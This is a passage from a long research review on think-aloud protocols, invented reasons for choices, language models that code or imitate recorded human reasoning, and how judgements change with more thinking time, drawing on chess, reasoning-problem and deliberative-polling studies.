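| Concurrent contents | "Big kitchen. Hm, that road, though." | The speaker starts explaining to a listener |
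| Remembered steps | "I looked at the size first, then I noticed the road." | She fills gaps in her memory with likely steps |
| Stated weights | "Size mattered about twice as much as the kitchen." | She reports what she thinks ought to matter |
| An answer to "why" | "I took it because it's a good place for children." | She gives a plausible cause that had no effect |

The evidence for the safest kind of report includes a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, in which people stated their rule before placing each card. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Stating a rule may have encouraged people to follow it, but so few mismatches make it unlikely that they invented many of their rules. Hurlburt's beeper interviews are slightly retrospective, but they are also relatively safe because they never ask why an experience occurred.

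Remembered steps come next because people can reconstruct them, as students seem to have done with addition in the 1989 experiment by Russo and colleagues. Stated weights are even riskier in ordinary life. Nobody thinks "twice as much" while looking round a house, so someone who later says one feature mattered twice as much as another has to sum up many moments of attention. The order isn't strict, because weights reported a few minutes after 100 simple choices could well be more accurate than steps recalled a week later.

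Answers to "why" are sometimes excellent. In another card-sorting study, people who had to give a reason for each placement gave one that fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be right when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. For example, a person knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. But a "why" question covers everything that affected the decision, including things the person never noticed, and people nearly always have an answer.

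Written justifications usually carry a higher risk of invented reasons. AI training data contain many of them, such as a reviewer's explanation of a score or a rater's explanation of why one answer is better than another. The writer has often already decided, is trying to convince a reader and can delete whatever sounds weak. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which people who wrote down their ideas gave fewer ideas than people who spoke, or different ones, apparently because they were evaluating and censoring themselves. MIRI therefore had good reason to keep explanations added afterwards out of its dungeon runs.

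Johansson and colleagues found little that distinguished real reasons from invented ones, so a developer can't count on filtering out false justifications by their wording. It would be more useful to give other people the same question and the writer's decision, ask them to justify it, and compare their answers with the writer's. If they match, the writer's justification may still be a sound argument, and a system could learn from it what people accept as a good reason. But it would reveal little about how this writer reached the decision.

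### A false reason can become a real one

Even a false reason can influence what a person thinks next. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly reversing some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to argue for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had moved towards the false answers, but those who had given arguments had moved considerably further. A second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same pattern. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review of research on consciousness, describes a similar lasting change after researchers switched people's answers to a moral survey.

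One explanation is that people treat their own past behaviour as evidence of what they like. They see that they chose something before, infer that they must have valued it, and choose accordingly. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, quote a passage that describes this as "self-herding". An argument would strengthen the effect by giving people something to remember and build on. But the change may not last. In the poster study by Wilson and colleagues, people's original preferences seemed to return within a few weeks.

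The house-hunter may have chosen the home because it was the last one she saw. If she tells a friend that she chose it for the children, she may spend the next week reading about local schools, then turn down a better home because the schools there are worse. Her remark would help explain the second decision even though it gave a false reason for the first. Anyone using her record to predict her later judgement should keep the remark, but date it to when she made it rather than treat it as the reason for her earlier choice.

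## What have language models learned from recorded human thinking?

Language models can now do most of the coding that once kept think-aloud studies small. Researchers have used them to code thousands of recordings and to predict what the speakers will choose. They have also asked the models to think aloud as a person would.

### Nearly 5,000 attempts at the Game of 24

Wurgaft and colleagues recruited people online to attempt ten Game of 24 puzzles each, with three minutes per puzzle. No experimenter was there to say "Keep on talking", so a program detected speech and, every 20 seconds, prompted anyone who had been too quiet. After each puzzle, participants rated how much of their thinking they had voiced, and a low rating triggered another reminder.

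Speech-recognition software then transcribed the recordings. It tends to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you", so the researchers discarded those transcripts. They also used a language model to identify other transcripts that contained nothing about the puzzle. They excluded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts (nearly a fifth) for lack of relevant speech, and other exclusions left 4,947 attempts from 541 people. If some participants stayed quiet because they rarely think in words, the remaining recordings over-represent people who think in words.

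Next, a language model coded each transcript as a search graph, with the same kinds of states and operators as the earlier table. The graph shows a subgoal as a link running backwards from 24, so the invented player's plan to make a three would link 24 to the pair 3 and 8. Following ten examples from the researchers, the model wrote a short program to build each graph. An automatic check tested for mistakes, such as wrong sums or numbers the player no longer had, and the model had up to five chances to correct them.

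Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand and compared their graphs with each other and with those of seven language models. They measured disagreement by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, then dividing by the size of the graphs. For example, the table for the invented player has ten states and nine operators. If a second coder missed her first false start, "Five minus two", the two codings would differ by one state and one operator, a distance of 2/19, or about 0.11.

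All seven models agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came fairly close. It coded the whole collection in less than two hours for $74, a job that would have taken 816 hours at the human coders' pace.

The models also saw the answer each player had submitted. This may help with unclear recordings, but it also lets a model fill in steps towards the answer that the player never voiced. The human coders had the same information and could have made the same mistake, so their agreement with the models doesn't rule out this error.

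Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 49 per cent for people who thought aloud about the same ones, and took an average of 118 seconds rather than 125. The difference in time was statistically significant, while the difference in accuracy fell just short of significance (p = .067). The same puzzles were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not greatly change people's method. This is roughly what Ericsson and Simon predicted, though talking may have made people slightly worse at the puzzles.

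Players tried addition most often, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, and seldom tried division. On the 29 puzzles that require division, they succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent on the others. Of the people who failed one of these puzzles, 47 per cent never tried dividing. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people often fail because they don't consider the right operation. The recordings show only that people didn't mention division, and some may have considered it and dismissed it too quickly to say so. But the low success rate makes the explanation plausible.

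The invented player was unusual in aiming for a three. People set a subgoal in only 9 per cent of attempts, and 58 per cent of participants never set one. They solved 65 per cent of the puzzles on which they set one subgoal and 53 per cent of those on which they set none. These patterns weakened or disappeared when two other models did the coding. Those models made more errors, so Claude's result may be right, but someone needs to check it by hand.

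People also shared habits. Players working on the same puzzle tried the same sequences of two or three operations far more often than a program making random legal moves did. Without such regularities, a system could learn little from one person's transcript that applied to anyone else.

### Predicting a choice from speech

In *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024) tested whether a transcript of someone thinking aloud helps predict their decision. They gave 72 undergraduates 19 choices between gambles from the 1979 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The students voiced their thoughts before pressing a button to choose. Without any training on the task, GPT-4 correctly predicted 83 per cent of the choices from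 the transcripts and descriptions of the gambles. With the descriptions alone, it correctly predicted 51 per cent, which is about chance.

In a larger experiment, 468 people made between 60 and 100 choices each. Language models with transcripts again made the best predictions, beating prospect theory and two neural networks. But the task was harder, and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the data predicted about 69 per cent of the choices correctly.

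*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, reports on 44,038 transcripts paired with risky choices. Language models that used the transcripts again predicted choices better than classic psychological models and neural networks. A few examples were enough for the predictions to carry over to other people, and the transcripts guided the models towards more human-like reasoning. The researchers conclude that verbal reports contain information about decisions that behaviour alone does not.

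The transcripts may predict choices simply because some participants announce them. Someone who says "I'll take the second one" just before pressing the button makes the choice easy to predict but reveals nothing about how they reached it. The 2024 report describes no attempt to remove such announcements. If the transcripts contain many of them, the comparison with prospect theory is unfair, because prospect theory predicts the choice from the gambles, while the language model can read it in the transcript.

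Deleting the announcements would only partly solve the problem. The woman in the earlier example said, "Double the chance. Yeah, that one." She didn't name either gamble, but anyone who can see them can tell she chose B. Deleting "that one" wouldn't help much, because "Double the chance" still points to B, and deleting that too would remove her reasoning.

A better test would be to cut each transcript off at several points, perhaps a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and see how early adding it improves a prediction based on the gambles and the person's other choices. If it helps only in the last few seconds, the model is mostly recognising conclusions. An early improvement would be more interesting, although people may also decide silently before they talk about the decision.

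### Reasons that carry over to other choices

A stricter test uses what someone has said about some choices to predict other choices. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) did this with 86 German-speaking participants, who made 20 choices between gambles with money at stake. After each choice, the participants wrote down how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words.

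The researchers listed 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the gamble whose worst outcome is better. They wrote each reason as a sentence and as a formula that picks one of the gambles. A language model then read each report and rated its confidence that the person had used each reason. On 95 per cent of trials, the person had chosen the gamble that most of the identified reasons favoured.

The model was good at reading the reports, but that doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the choices, since people also gave fitting reasons for the photographs that Johansson and colleagues had swapped in. Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that people partly reconstruct their reasons when they explain a choice afterwards. The model also found a median of seven reasons per report, and the reports were short, so some of these reasons are probably different descriptions of the same thought.

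They also tried to predict choices without using the accompanying reports. They counted how often each reason appeared in 80 per cent of the trials and used those frequencies to predict the choices in the other 20 per cent.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The report on the same choice | 95% |
| The same person's reasons on other problems | 65.1% |
| Everyone's reasons on all problems | 65.1% |
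| Other people's reasons on the same problem | 76.3% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these data | 73.1% |
| Prospect theory, with published settings | 74.8% |

The model was much less accurate without the report on the choice it was predicting. A person's own reasons on other problems predicted the choice no better than everyone's reasons pooled, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn how a particular person thinks and apply it to a new question.

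The best result in the table without the matching report relied on other people's explanations of their choices on the same problem. Those reports did not improve accuracy, since the researchers did equally well by inferring reasons from the choices alone. The reports did help narrow down the explanations, as predictions based on them used the equivalent of about 25 reasons on average, compared with 40 for predictions based on choices.

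What someone says about one political or religious issue might reveal much more about their view of the next than it does with these gambles. Most of the gambles came from the research behind prospect theory, which set out to describe what the majority prefers, so they leave less room for personal differences.

### Recovering a strategy

Researchers can also use transcripts to study how someone chooses, and a stated choice reveals less about that than about what they chose. In the experiments in *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols*, people thought aloud while choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Suppose the options are $40 today and $60 in a month. One person might judge how attractive each offer is as a whole, while another might compare the two amounts and then the two delays, and both might decide to wait for the $60.

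Three language models rated each transcript for signs of the two methods. The ratings reflected differences between people that also appeared when the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how to choose, and the ratings reflected the resulting change in strategy. This is a good check because the researchers knew what people were trying to do. However, people may borrow words from their instructions, which would make an instructed strategy easier to spot than a spontaneous one.

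*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* describes a more ambitious use of transcripts, also from 72 people making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model read some of the choices, with or without the transcripts, and wrote a small program to predict what that person would choose. The researchers tested the program on ten other choices, showed the language model the best program so far and asked for a better one. The prompts didn't include those ten choices or their transcripts, so the language model couldn't get the answers from people saying their choices aloud.

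They scored the programs with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a program for giving high probability to what the person actually chose and penalises it for complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable settings in the program, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability that the program gives to the person's actual choices. A lower score is better. Using transcripts improved the score for 59.7 per cent of people and changed the type of program for 69.4 per cent. The most common change was from a program that directly compares the values of the two gambles to one that first combines everything about each gamble into a single value. These two types are similar, but the researchers maintain that they differ in more than how the code is written.

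The scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used the same ten choices to guide each search, to pick the best of ten searches per person, and to score the winner. A program that guesses at random has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least eight of ten choices right, but the best of ten such programs has about a 43 per cent chance. The researchers selected programs in the same way with and without transcripts, so this doesn't explain by itself why the transcripts helped. But if transcripts led the language model to write more varied programs, they would have given it more chances of a lucky fit. A clean test would set aside some choices for the final score, which is difficult with only 19 per person.

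The 59.7 per cent figure represents 43 of 72 people. If transcripts made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in eight. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = .001), so the scores that improved probably changed by more than those that worsened.

The change of type is harder to interpret, because the study doesn't give the rate at which the type changes when the search is repeated without transcripts. If there were three equally common types and each search landed on one at random, two searches for the same person would disagree 67 per cent of the time, which is close to the reported 69.4 per cent. Chance would produce fewer changes if one type were more common than the others, so the transcripts may well have had an effect, but the 69.4 per cent figure doesn't measure that effect.

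The researchers could check this with the searches they have already run by comparing, for each person, the winner of five searches without transcripts with the winner of the other five. They could also give the language model somebody else's transcripts. If the type changed as often as it did with the person's own transcripts, the extra text would be causing the change, rather than what the person was thinking.

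### Imitating a student

Imitation requires a model to produce the next thought itself, instead of coding a person's remarks or making predictions from them. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks that ten students had made while working on chemistry problems with a computer tutor. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark and told it to act as a novice and produce the next one. In another version, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

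When one student said only "Two atoms", the model reconstructed the whole problem and laid out a solution. It gave another full explanation after "Let's get the second hint". The model's remarks were generally longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. Extra context doubled this gap in coherence, from 0.22 to 0.44 on the researchers' measure.

The model was also overconfident about the students. They got about 36 per cent of the steps right, but it estimated their chances at 69 per cent on average, rising to 83 per cent with more context. Its estimates barely distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong. Given one of each, the model would rate the right one as more likely to succeed 53 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent with more context, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

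The sample was small, with ten students working on one subject, and GPT-4.1 was already an older model when the researchers ran it at the end of 2025. They deliberately kept the instructions short and did not train the model on any of the transcripts. But a smaller open model showed the same pattern. Borchers and colleagues suggest that language models learn mostly from polished solutions and lack the memory limits that make people hesitate or lose track. They think realistic imitation will probably require training on real think-aloud recordings.

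A convincing simulated student must hold on to a mistake, not just sound more hesitant. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), researchers gave simulated students a particular misconception, then gave them feedback that addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or only indicated that the answer was wrong. A real student should benefit most from feedback on the actual misunderstanding. The simulated students corrected their answers at similarly high rates in all three cases, apparently because the models treated any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly.

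A model may reproduce a student's wrong answer without reproducing the thinking behind it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) presents a method for generating different lines of reasoning that lead to the same error. For example, a child who writes 32 − 17 = 25 may always subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, taking two from seven and one from three. Or the child may correctly turn the two into a twelve and subtract seven, but forget to reduce the three. On 34 − 16, the first error would give 22 and the second would give 28. A simulator that had learned one error when the child was making the other could therefore match the child's answer to 32 − 17 but miss the answer to 34 − 16.

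### Human and model traces on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared human speech with the reasoning that language models write out by default. People thought aloud about 30 problems: ten story problems with definite answers, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. This produced 1,346 traces. Fifteen open models each attempted every problem once, producing another 450.

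One problem concerned a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. A participant decided that the two friends had mismatched communication styles, and talked about their own reasons for valuing prompt replies. A small model, Olmo 3 7B, reached the same conclusion but wrote about the situation as an outside observer would. Its response was 744 words long, and the participant's was 285.

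GPT-4.1 scored every trace from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on each of 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal. After an adjustment for length, most features were more common in the model traces, but people more often took account of their circumstances and assessed their own knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that people thinking aloud leave out practised steps, which could partly explain why many features were rarer in the human traces.

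Errors were more apparent in the human traces than in the models'. Human traces had an average logical coherence score of 1.81 when the answer was correct and 1.02 when it was wrong, while the difference for models was only 0.18. People who went wrong also spent more of their reasoning on their own abilities, saying, for example, that they were not good at this type of problem. Checking made up a much smaller share of failed model traces than of successful ones, but the failed traces still read smoothly.

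GPT-4.1 might have scored fluent writing as sound reasoning and hesitant speech as confusion. That can't be the whole explanation, because correct human traces scored nearly as high for coherence as correct model traces, which averaged 1.94. But for problems without a checkable answer, GPT-4.1 judged responses against a reference answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the human "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements. If people also did worse on these open-ended problems, where everyone's traces contained fewer of the 28 features, combining all the problems would exaggerate the difference between successful and failed traces.

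People and models also responded differently to uncertainty. On open-ended problems, people paid somewhat more attention to their goals and their own limits than they did on story problems, while models paid less. Models also checked their work much less when there was no definite answer, while people checked theirs about as often either way. If model-written records were used to make up for a shortage of human ones, they would probably be tidiest on the questions a person would struggle with.

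### Training on human records

Some developers have already used language models to fill in reasons that people didn't record. *Customer-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to imitate individual online shoppers. Its data covered 5,856 actions by 49 people, but the shoppers supplied only 207 of the reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest after seeing the web page and what the shopper had done, with some real reasons as examples. Most of the "thoughts" in the training data are therefore Claude's guesses about why a person took an action it had already been shown.

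In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,174 notes from 1,058 chatbot users about why they had sent a message or what they thought of the reply. They used these notes to rewrite replies, and propose the rewritten replies as training material for personalised assistants. This could teach an assistant what its users want, which they often don't say in their messages. It is less likely to teach the assistant how users would work through a difficult question, since the assistant does most of the work in these conversations.

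Models can also be trained to explain decisions. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report both good explanations and strong predictions. However, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that predicting a decision, offering a rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements, and that each needs its own evidence.

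The most direct attempts to match people's mistakes come from education. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reviews many studies that fine-tuned language models to predict students' errors, particularly in mathematics, and newer work that trains models on records of students programming. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* reports that fine-tuning can make simulated students substantially more realistic. But these models learn mainly from students' written work, and none of these projects trained a model on people's spoken reasoning and then tested whether it made the same mistakes they do.

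The Game of 24 recordings would suit such a test. Researchers could train a model on some of the puzzles and have it think aloud about the others many times. If the model imitates people well, its success rates across puzzles should correlate with theirs at close to .83, the correlation Wurgaft and colleagues found between random groups of 30 participants. It should fail about four in five of the puzzles that need division, often without trying to divide. The researchers could also compare its search graphs with people's to see whether it tries the same unsuccessful steps.

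## How do judgements change when people have more time?

The closest comparison of people's early spoken thoughts with their later judgement comes from a chess experiment that Jerad Moxley, Ericsson, Neil Charness and Ralf Krampe published in 2012. Players thought aloud about a position for five minutes and then chose a move. Chess software scored both the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose.

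In the results summarised by *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026), both stronger and weaker players ended up with better moves than the ones they had mentioned first, especially in the difficult positions. Overall, players stuck with their first move 45 per cent of the time. The stronger players had an average Elo rating of 2194, and the weaker ones 1836. Elo ratings reflect results against other rated players, and a player with that much of an advantage should score about 89 per cent of the points.

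| Players who chose the first move they had mentioned | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

In the difficult positions, about three-quarters of players' final choices differed from the first move they mentioned, regardless of the players' strength.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object that the first move a player mentions isn't a quick judgement. Players usually start by familiarising themselves with the position, which took an average of 3.1 minutes in de Groot's experiments and 2.3 minutes in a later study. Moxley's players had only five minutes in total, so they probably spent less time on this, but they still did some thinking before naming a move. If so, the experiment may understate how much a player's choice changes after the first glance.

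A player may also mention a move only to reject it. "Knight takes, no, that loses the queen" begins with a move that the player never preferred. Researchers therefore need to ask for a judgement early on if they want to measure whether it changes.

### Choosing a move twice

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) compared the quick and final choices of 34 chess players in four positions. Players had 15 seconds to write down the best move and another 45 seconds to list other moves worth considering. They then had four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated each move from 1 (a blunder that loses the game) to 5 (the best move). The quick choices averaged 3.05 and the final ones 3.36. But the ten strongest players, whose chess ratings averaged 2506, seemed to gain nothing from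 the extra time.

In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the procedure online with 92 players, most of them weaker. They kept their first move in 37 per cent of cases. Raab and colleagues take this as a sign that the players used Take-the-First, a shortcut of choosing the first option that comes to mind. But players considered only two or three moves per position on average, so picking at random from their own lists would have produced a similar figure.

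Raab and colleagues also conclude that the players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the averages they report.

| Position | Average rating of quick move | Average rating with more time | First move kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical (one precise move can decide the game) | 2.22 | 3.11 | 28% |
| Strategic (the player needs a long-term plan) | 2.41 | 2.75 | 47% |

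Players listed an average of 1.9 alternatives to their first move within the first minute, and only about 0.5 more in the next four minutes. So most of the moves they considered came up in the first minute, but these averages don't show how often the final choice was among them.

Masters probably do gain from extra time. The claim that they don't relies on ten players, and the evidence that masters responded to time differently from weaker players fell short of statistical significance (p = .07). Vidulich and Tsang have stronger evidence from 20 grandmasters who played both slow games, with about three minutes per move, and blitz games, with about seven and a half seconds. In the slow games, a computer found a better move 20 per cent of the time, and the average mistake was equivalent to losing 0.98 pawns. In blitz, those figures rose to 27 per cent and 1.45 pawns. Eighteen of the 20 did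 worse in blitz on a measure that combines the frequency and size of mistakes.

In both studies, players could not choose how much time they had overall. When people decide how long to think, slow answers can look worse than fast ones. Vidulich and Tsang also studied world championship games, in which moves that took less than a minute were the least likely to be mistakes. The champions probably moved quickly when they could already see what to do. But they made more serious errors when they had to move quickly because they were running out of time.

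Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found a similar pattern in more than 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. Players thought longer when the deep search made more difference, and stronger players showed this tendency more. A long pause in a recording may therefore be a sign that further thought could change the answer.

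### A quick answer, then a slow one

Psychologists who study reasoning also use the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then answer the same question again with as much time as they like. Many researchers add a time limit to the first answer, along with a memory task that leaves people less capacity for working through the problem. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, participants briefly saw a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid and had to remember it while answering a problem within three seconds. They then picked out the pattern from four options.

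*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* acknowledges that there is no established threshold for how much pressure is enough to prevent deliberation. In one of its experiments, participants had six seconds to give their first answer. A repeat of the experiment gave them five and a half seconds and a harder pattern. Some deliberation may still have gone into the quick first answers in such a study.

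Many of the problems have both a tempting answer and a better one. Suppose a researcher randomly picks one person from a group of 995 accountants and 5 actors, and that person is outgoing and loves attention. Many people guess that the person is an actor. But there are 199 accountants for every actor, so "accountant" is the better guess unless actors are at least 199 times as likely as accountants to fit the description.

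Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, frequently found that people's first answer to such problems was already correct, and that they gave it quickly and with high confidence. On the traditional view, people who get these problems right think of the tempting answer first and then correct it. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews this kind of research and reports that the "vast majority" of logically sound answers after rethinking had also been the person's first answer.

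The finding extends to simpler tasks. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* found that in the Stroop and flanker tasks, people who were right in the end had often been right at first. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore the ones around it.

In 2019, Bago and De Neys compared people's quick and final answers to moral dilemmas in which they could save several lives by sacrificing one. According to an influential theory, people recoil from the sacrifice at first and accept it only after deliberating. But most people who accepted it in their final answer had already accepted it in their quick one. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the result shows only that people's answers were stable.

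The share of correct final answers that were correct from the start is easy to misread. Here are some invented results for 100 people.

| | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong at first | 10 | 45 |

Forty of the 50 people who were right in the end (80 per cent) had been right at first, but only 10 of the 55 who were wrong at first (18 per cent) corrected themselves. A prediction that nobody would change their answer would be right for 85 of the 100 people, but wrong for all 10 who corrected themselves.

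People changed their minds much more often in the chess studies, perhaps because the tasks are so different. Someone choosing between "accountant" and "actor" can see both answers from the start. A chess player may have thirty or more legal moves, and has to work out the opponent's replies to find out what is wrong with the first move they consider. Deciding whether a city should build a tram line is more like chess, because people have to come up with the considerations themselves.

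### Correcting an answer or defending it

If most people keep their first answer, they may be using the extra time to find reasons for it. Deliberation would then mainly justify what people already think, whereas the traditional view is that it corrects their mistakes.

The chess results show that deliberation can correct people's judgements, since players switched to moves that a computer or a grandmaster rated more highly. The evidence from reasoning problems is weaker. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that time pressure and memory load make logically sound answers only slightly less frequent.

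Some of the evidence that people justify their answers comes from a 1976 experiment in which Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason gave people a logic puzzle and its supposed solution. Different people received different solutions, most of them wrong, and readily explained why theirs was correct. However, they had been told it was correct and hadn't come up with it themselves. The experiment shows how easily people find reasons for an answer, but it can't show how often they spend their thinking time doing this.

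People who keep a correct first answer may also be checking it. A check can show that the answer is wrong, whereas someone who is only looking for supporting reasons will usually find some. Researchers can't distinguish the two activities from the first and second answers and the time taken, but they sometimes could from a think-aloud record. In van Someren and colleagues' warm-up puzzle, a person who tries 25p for the bottle, adds £4.75 for the wine and gets £5 has checked the answer, unlike a person who says that 50p "sounds about right for a bottle".

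*Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes critics who argue that wrong answers can come from misunderstanding the problem. Some people who stay wrong may therefore not be defending their answer, and more time may not help them. Other critics suspect that some of the evidence for early logical thinking is due to the content or format of the problems.

Thompson and colleagues asked people how right their first answer felt. Those who felt less sure spent longer rethinking and were more likely to change their answer. People who think aloud often voice doubts, so a forecaster could use those doubts to predict who is likely to reconsider, but not what their new answer will be.

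### Intuitive and deliberate choosers

Extra time might also let people do the same kind of thinking more carefully. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested this with 128 people, who each made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw the predictions of four experts and how often each expert had been right in the past. This is one of the problems:

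| Expert's past accuracy | Stock A | Stock B |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | good | good |
| 79% | poor | good |
| 73% | good | poor |
| 63% | good | poor |

The first expert rates both stocks the same, so the choice depends on the other three. If the experts make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.73 / 0.27) × (0.63 / 0.37) ÷ (0.79 / 0.21) ≈ 1.2

A is therefore slightly better, but someone who simply follows the most accurate expert with a preference will choose B.

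Forst and Glöckner told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The first group averaged 5.6 seconds per choice and made the best choice 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91 per cent for the second group.

The researchers then compared several models with each person's choices, response times and confidence. For 59 per cent of people, the best fit was a network model in which all the evidence acts on both options at once until one option prevails. For another 28 per cent, it was a model that adds up the experts' predictions after weighting each one, and for the rest it was a simpler rule. Forst and Glöckner detected no difference between the groups in the mix of best-fitting models, and they conclude that a single process can account for both kinds of decision.

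That may be true of this task, but the task is very different from the deliberation that interests AI researchers. All the evidence was on the screen from the start, and even the deliberate group took less than ten seconds per choice. With only about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate shift in strategy. Because nobody made choices under both instructions, it also can't show which individuals would have changed their minds. Forst and Glöckner didn't ask people to think aloud, in case talking interfered with the process they wanted to study, so the experiment provides no early thoughts to compare with later ones.

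### More time or more information?

In all these experiments, people had the same information for their first and last answers. Outside the laboratory, people who take a week over a question usually look things up and talk to others, so if they change their minds, the extra thinking may have contributed little.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, combines these influences by design. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and then invite them to spend a weekend together. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. At the end they answer the same survey. The first such poll, held in Manchester in 1994, was about crime. The share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57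 to 38 per cent.

Participants may have learned something about prisons, heard an argument they hadn't thought of, or been swayed by the people at their table. They also had a weekend to think. The two surveys can't separate these causes or show what the same people would have concluded after a weekend of thinking alone.

Some later work has separated the effect of discussion from the effect of receiving information. In a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether nearby towns should share tax revenue. The researchers randomly chose which issue each group would discuss first, and surveyed everyone between the two discussions. This let them compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had received the same materials but not yet discussed it. Discussion substantially affected opinions about revenue sharing,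 which few people had thought about before, but had little effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue.

In an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, most of the change in jurors' judgements came while they were taking in information, before their formal discussions began. The jury had only about a dozen members, so this result is suggestive, but it is a reason not to credit discussion with every change that takes place at such an event.

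The distinction between more time and new information matters for proposals such as Christiano's, in which a few days of work include running experiments and consulting friends. A record of someone's first five minutes can't contain the result of an experiment they haven't run. A system predicting their answer would have to be given or predict what they would find out, and also predict how they would respond to it. To isolate the effect of time, a study would have to give everyone the same facts throughout and compare people who answered again immediately with people who had a day or a week to think.

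### What changes, and what gives warning?

The table shows several ways a person's second answer can relate to the first. In its example, a woman says after one minute that her city should build a tram line, then answers again a week later. "Untested" means that none of the experiments above compared people's early thoughts with that outcome.

| Outcome | Her answer a week later | Did early thoughts give any sign of it? |
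|---|---|---|
| No change | "Yes", for the same reasons | Yes, people who feel sure of a first answer are more likely to keep it |
| Greater confidence | "Definitely yes" | Untested |
| Correction | "No", because she had misread the cost | In part, since doubt makes a change more likely, but doesn't show what the new answer will be |
| New consideration | "Yes, but not past the shops", because she has thought of the building work | Untested |
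| Change of value | "No", because she now cares more about quiet streets than quick journeys | Untested |

These outcomes can overlap, since a new consideration may lead to a correction or simply make someone more confident.

Forst and Glöckner found no overall difference in confidence between their two groups, so confidence may not grow with thinking time. People can also find reasons for doubt when they think for longer. To predict confidence from early thoughts, a researcher could check whether people who begin by listing only points in favour become surer than people who mention points on both sides.

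New considerations are hard to predict because the early record doesn't contain them. The chess players listed about half a move more, on average, in their last four minutes, so new options do turn up late, though not very often when people have already spent time listing options. Early thoughts might still hint at what is missing. For example, if the woman has talked only about passengers, she has yet to consider anyone else the tram would affect.

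Changes in values are the hardest to identify. The jam and poster experiments suggest that giving reasons can change what people like, but they didn't test the effect of time alone. In a deliberative poll, someone who turns against prison may have changed their values or only learned that prison works less well than they thought. Researchers could separate the two by giving people all the facts at the start and asking how much each one matters to them, then asking again a week later. If people also thought aloud in the first session, researchers could check whether those whose priorities later shifted had already sounded torn.

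## Has anyone predicted slow judgements from quick ones?

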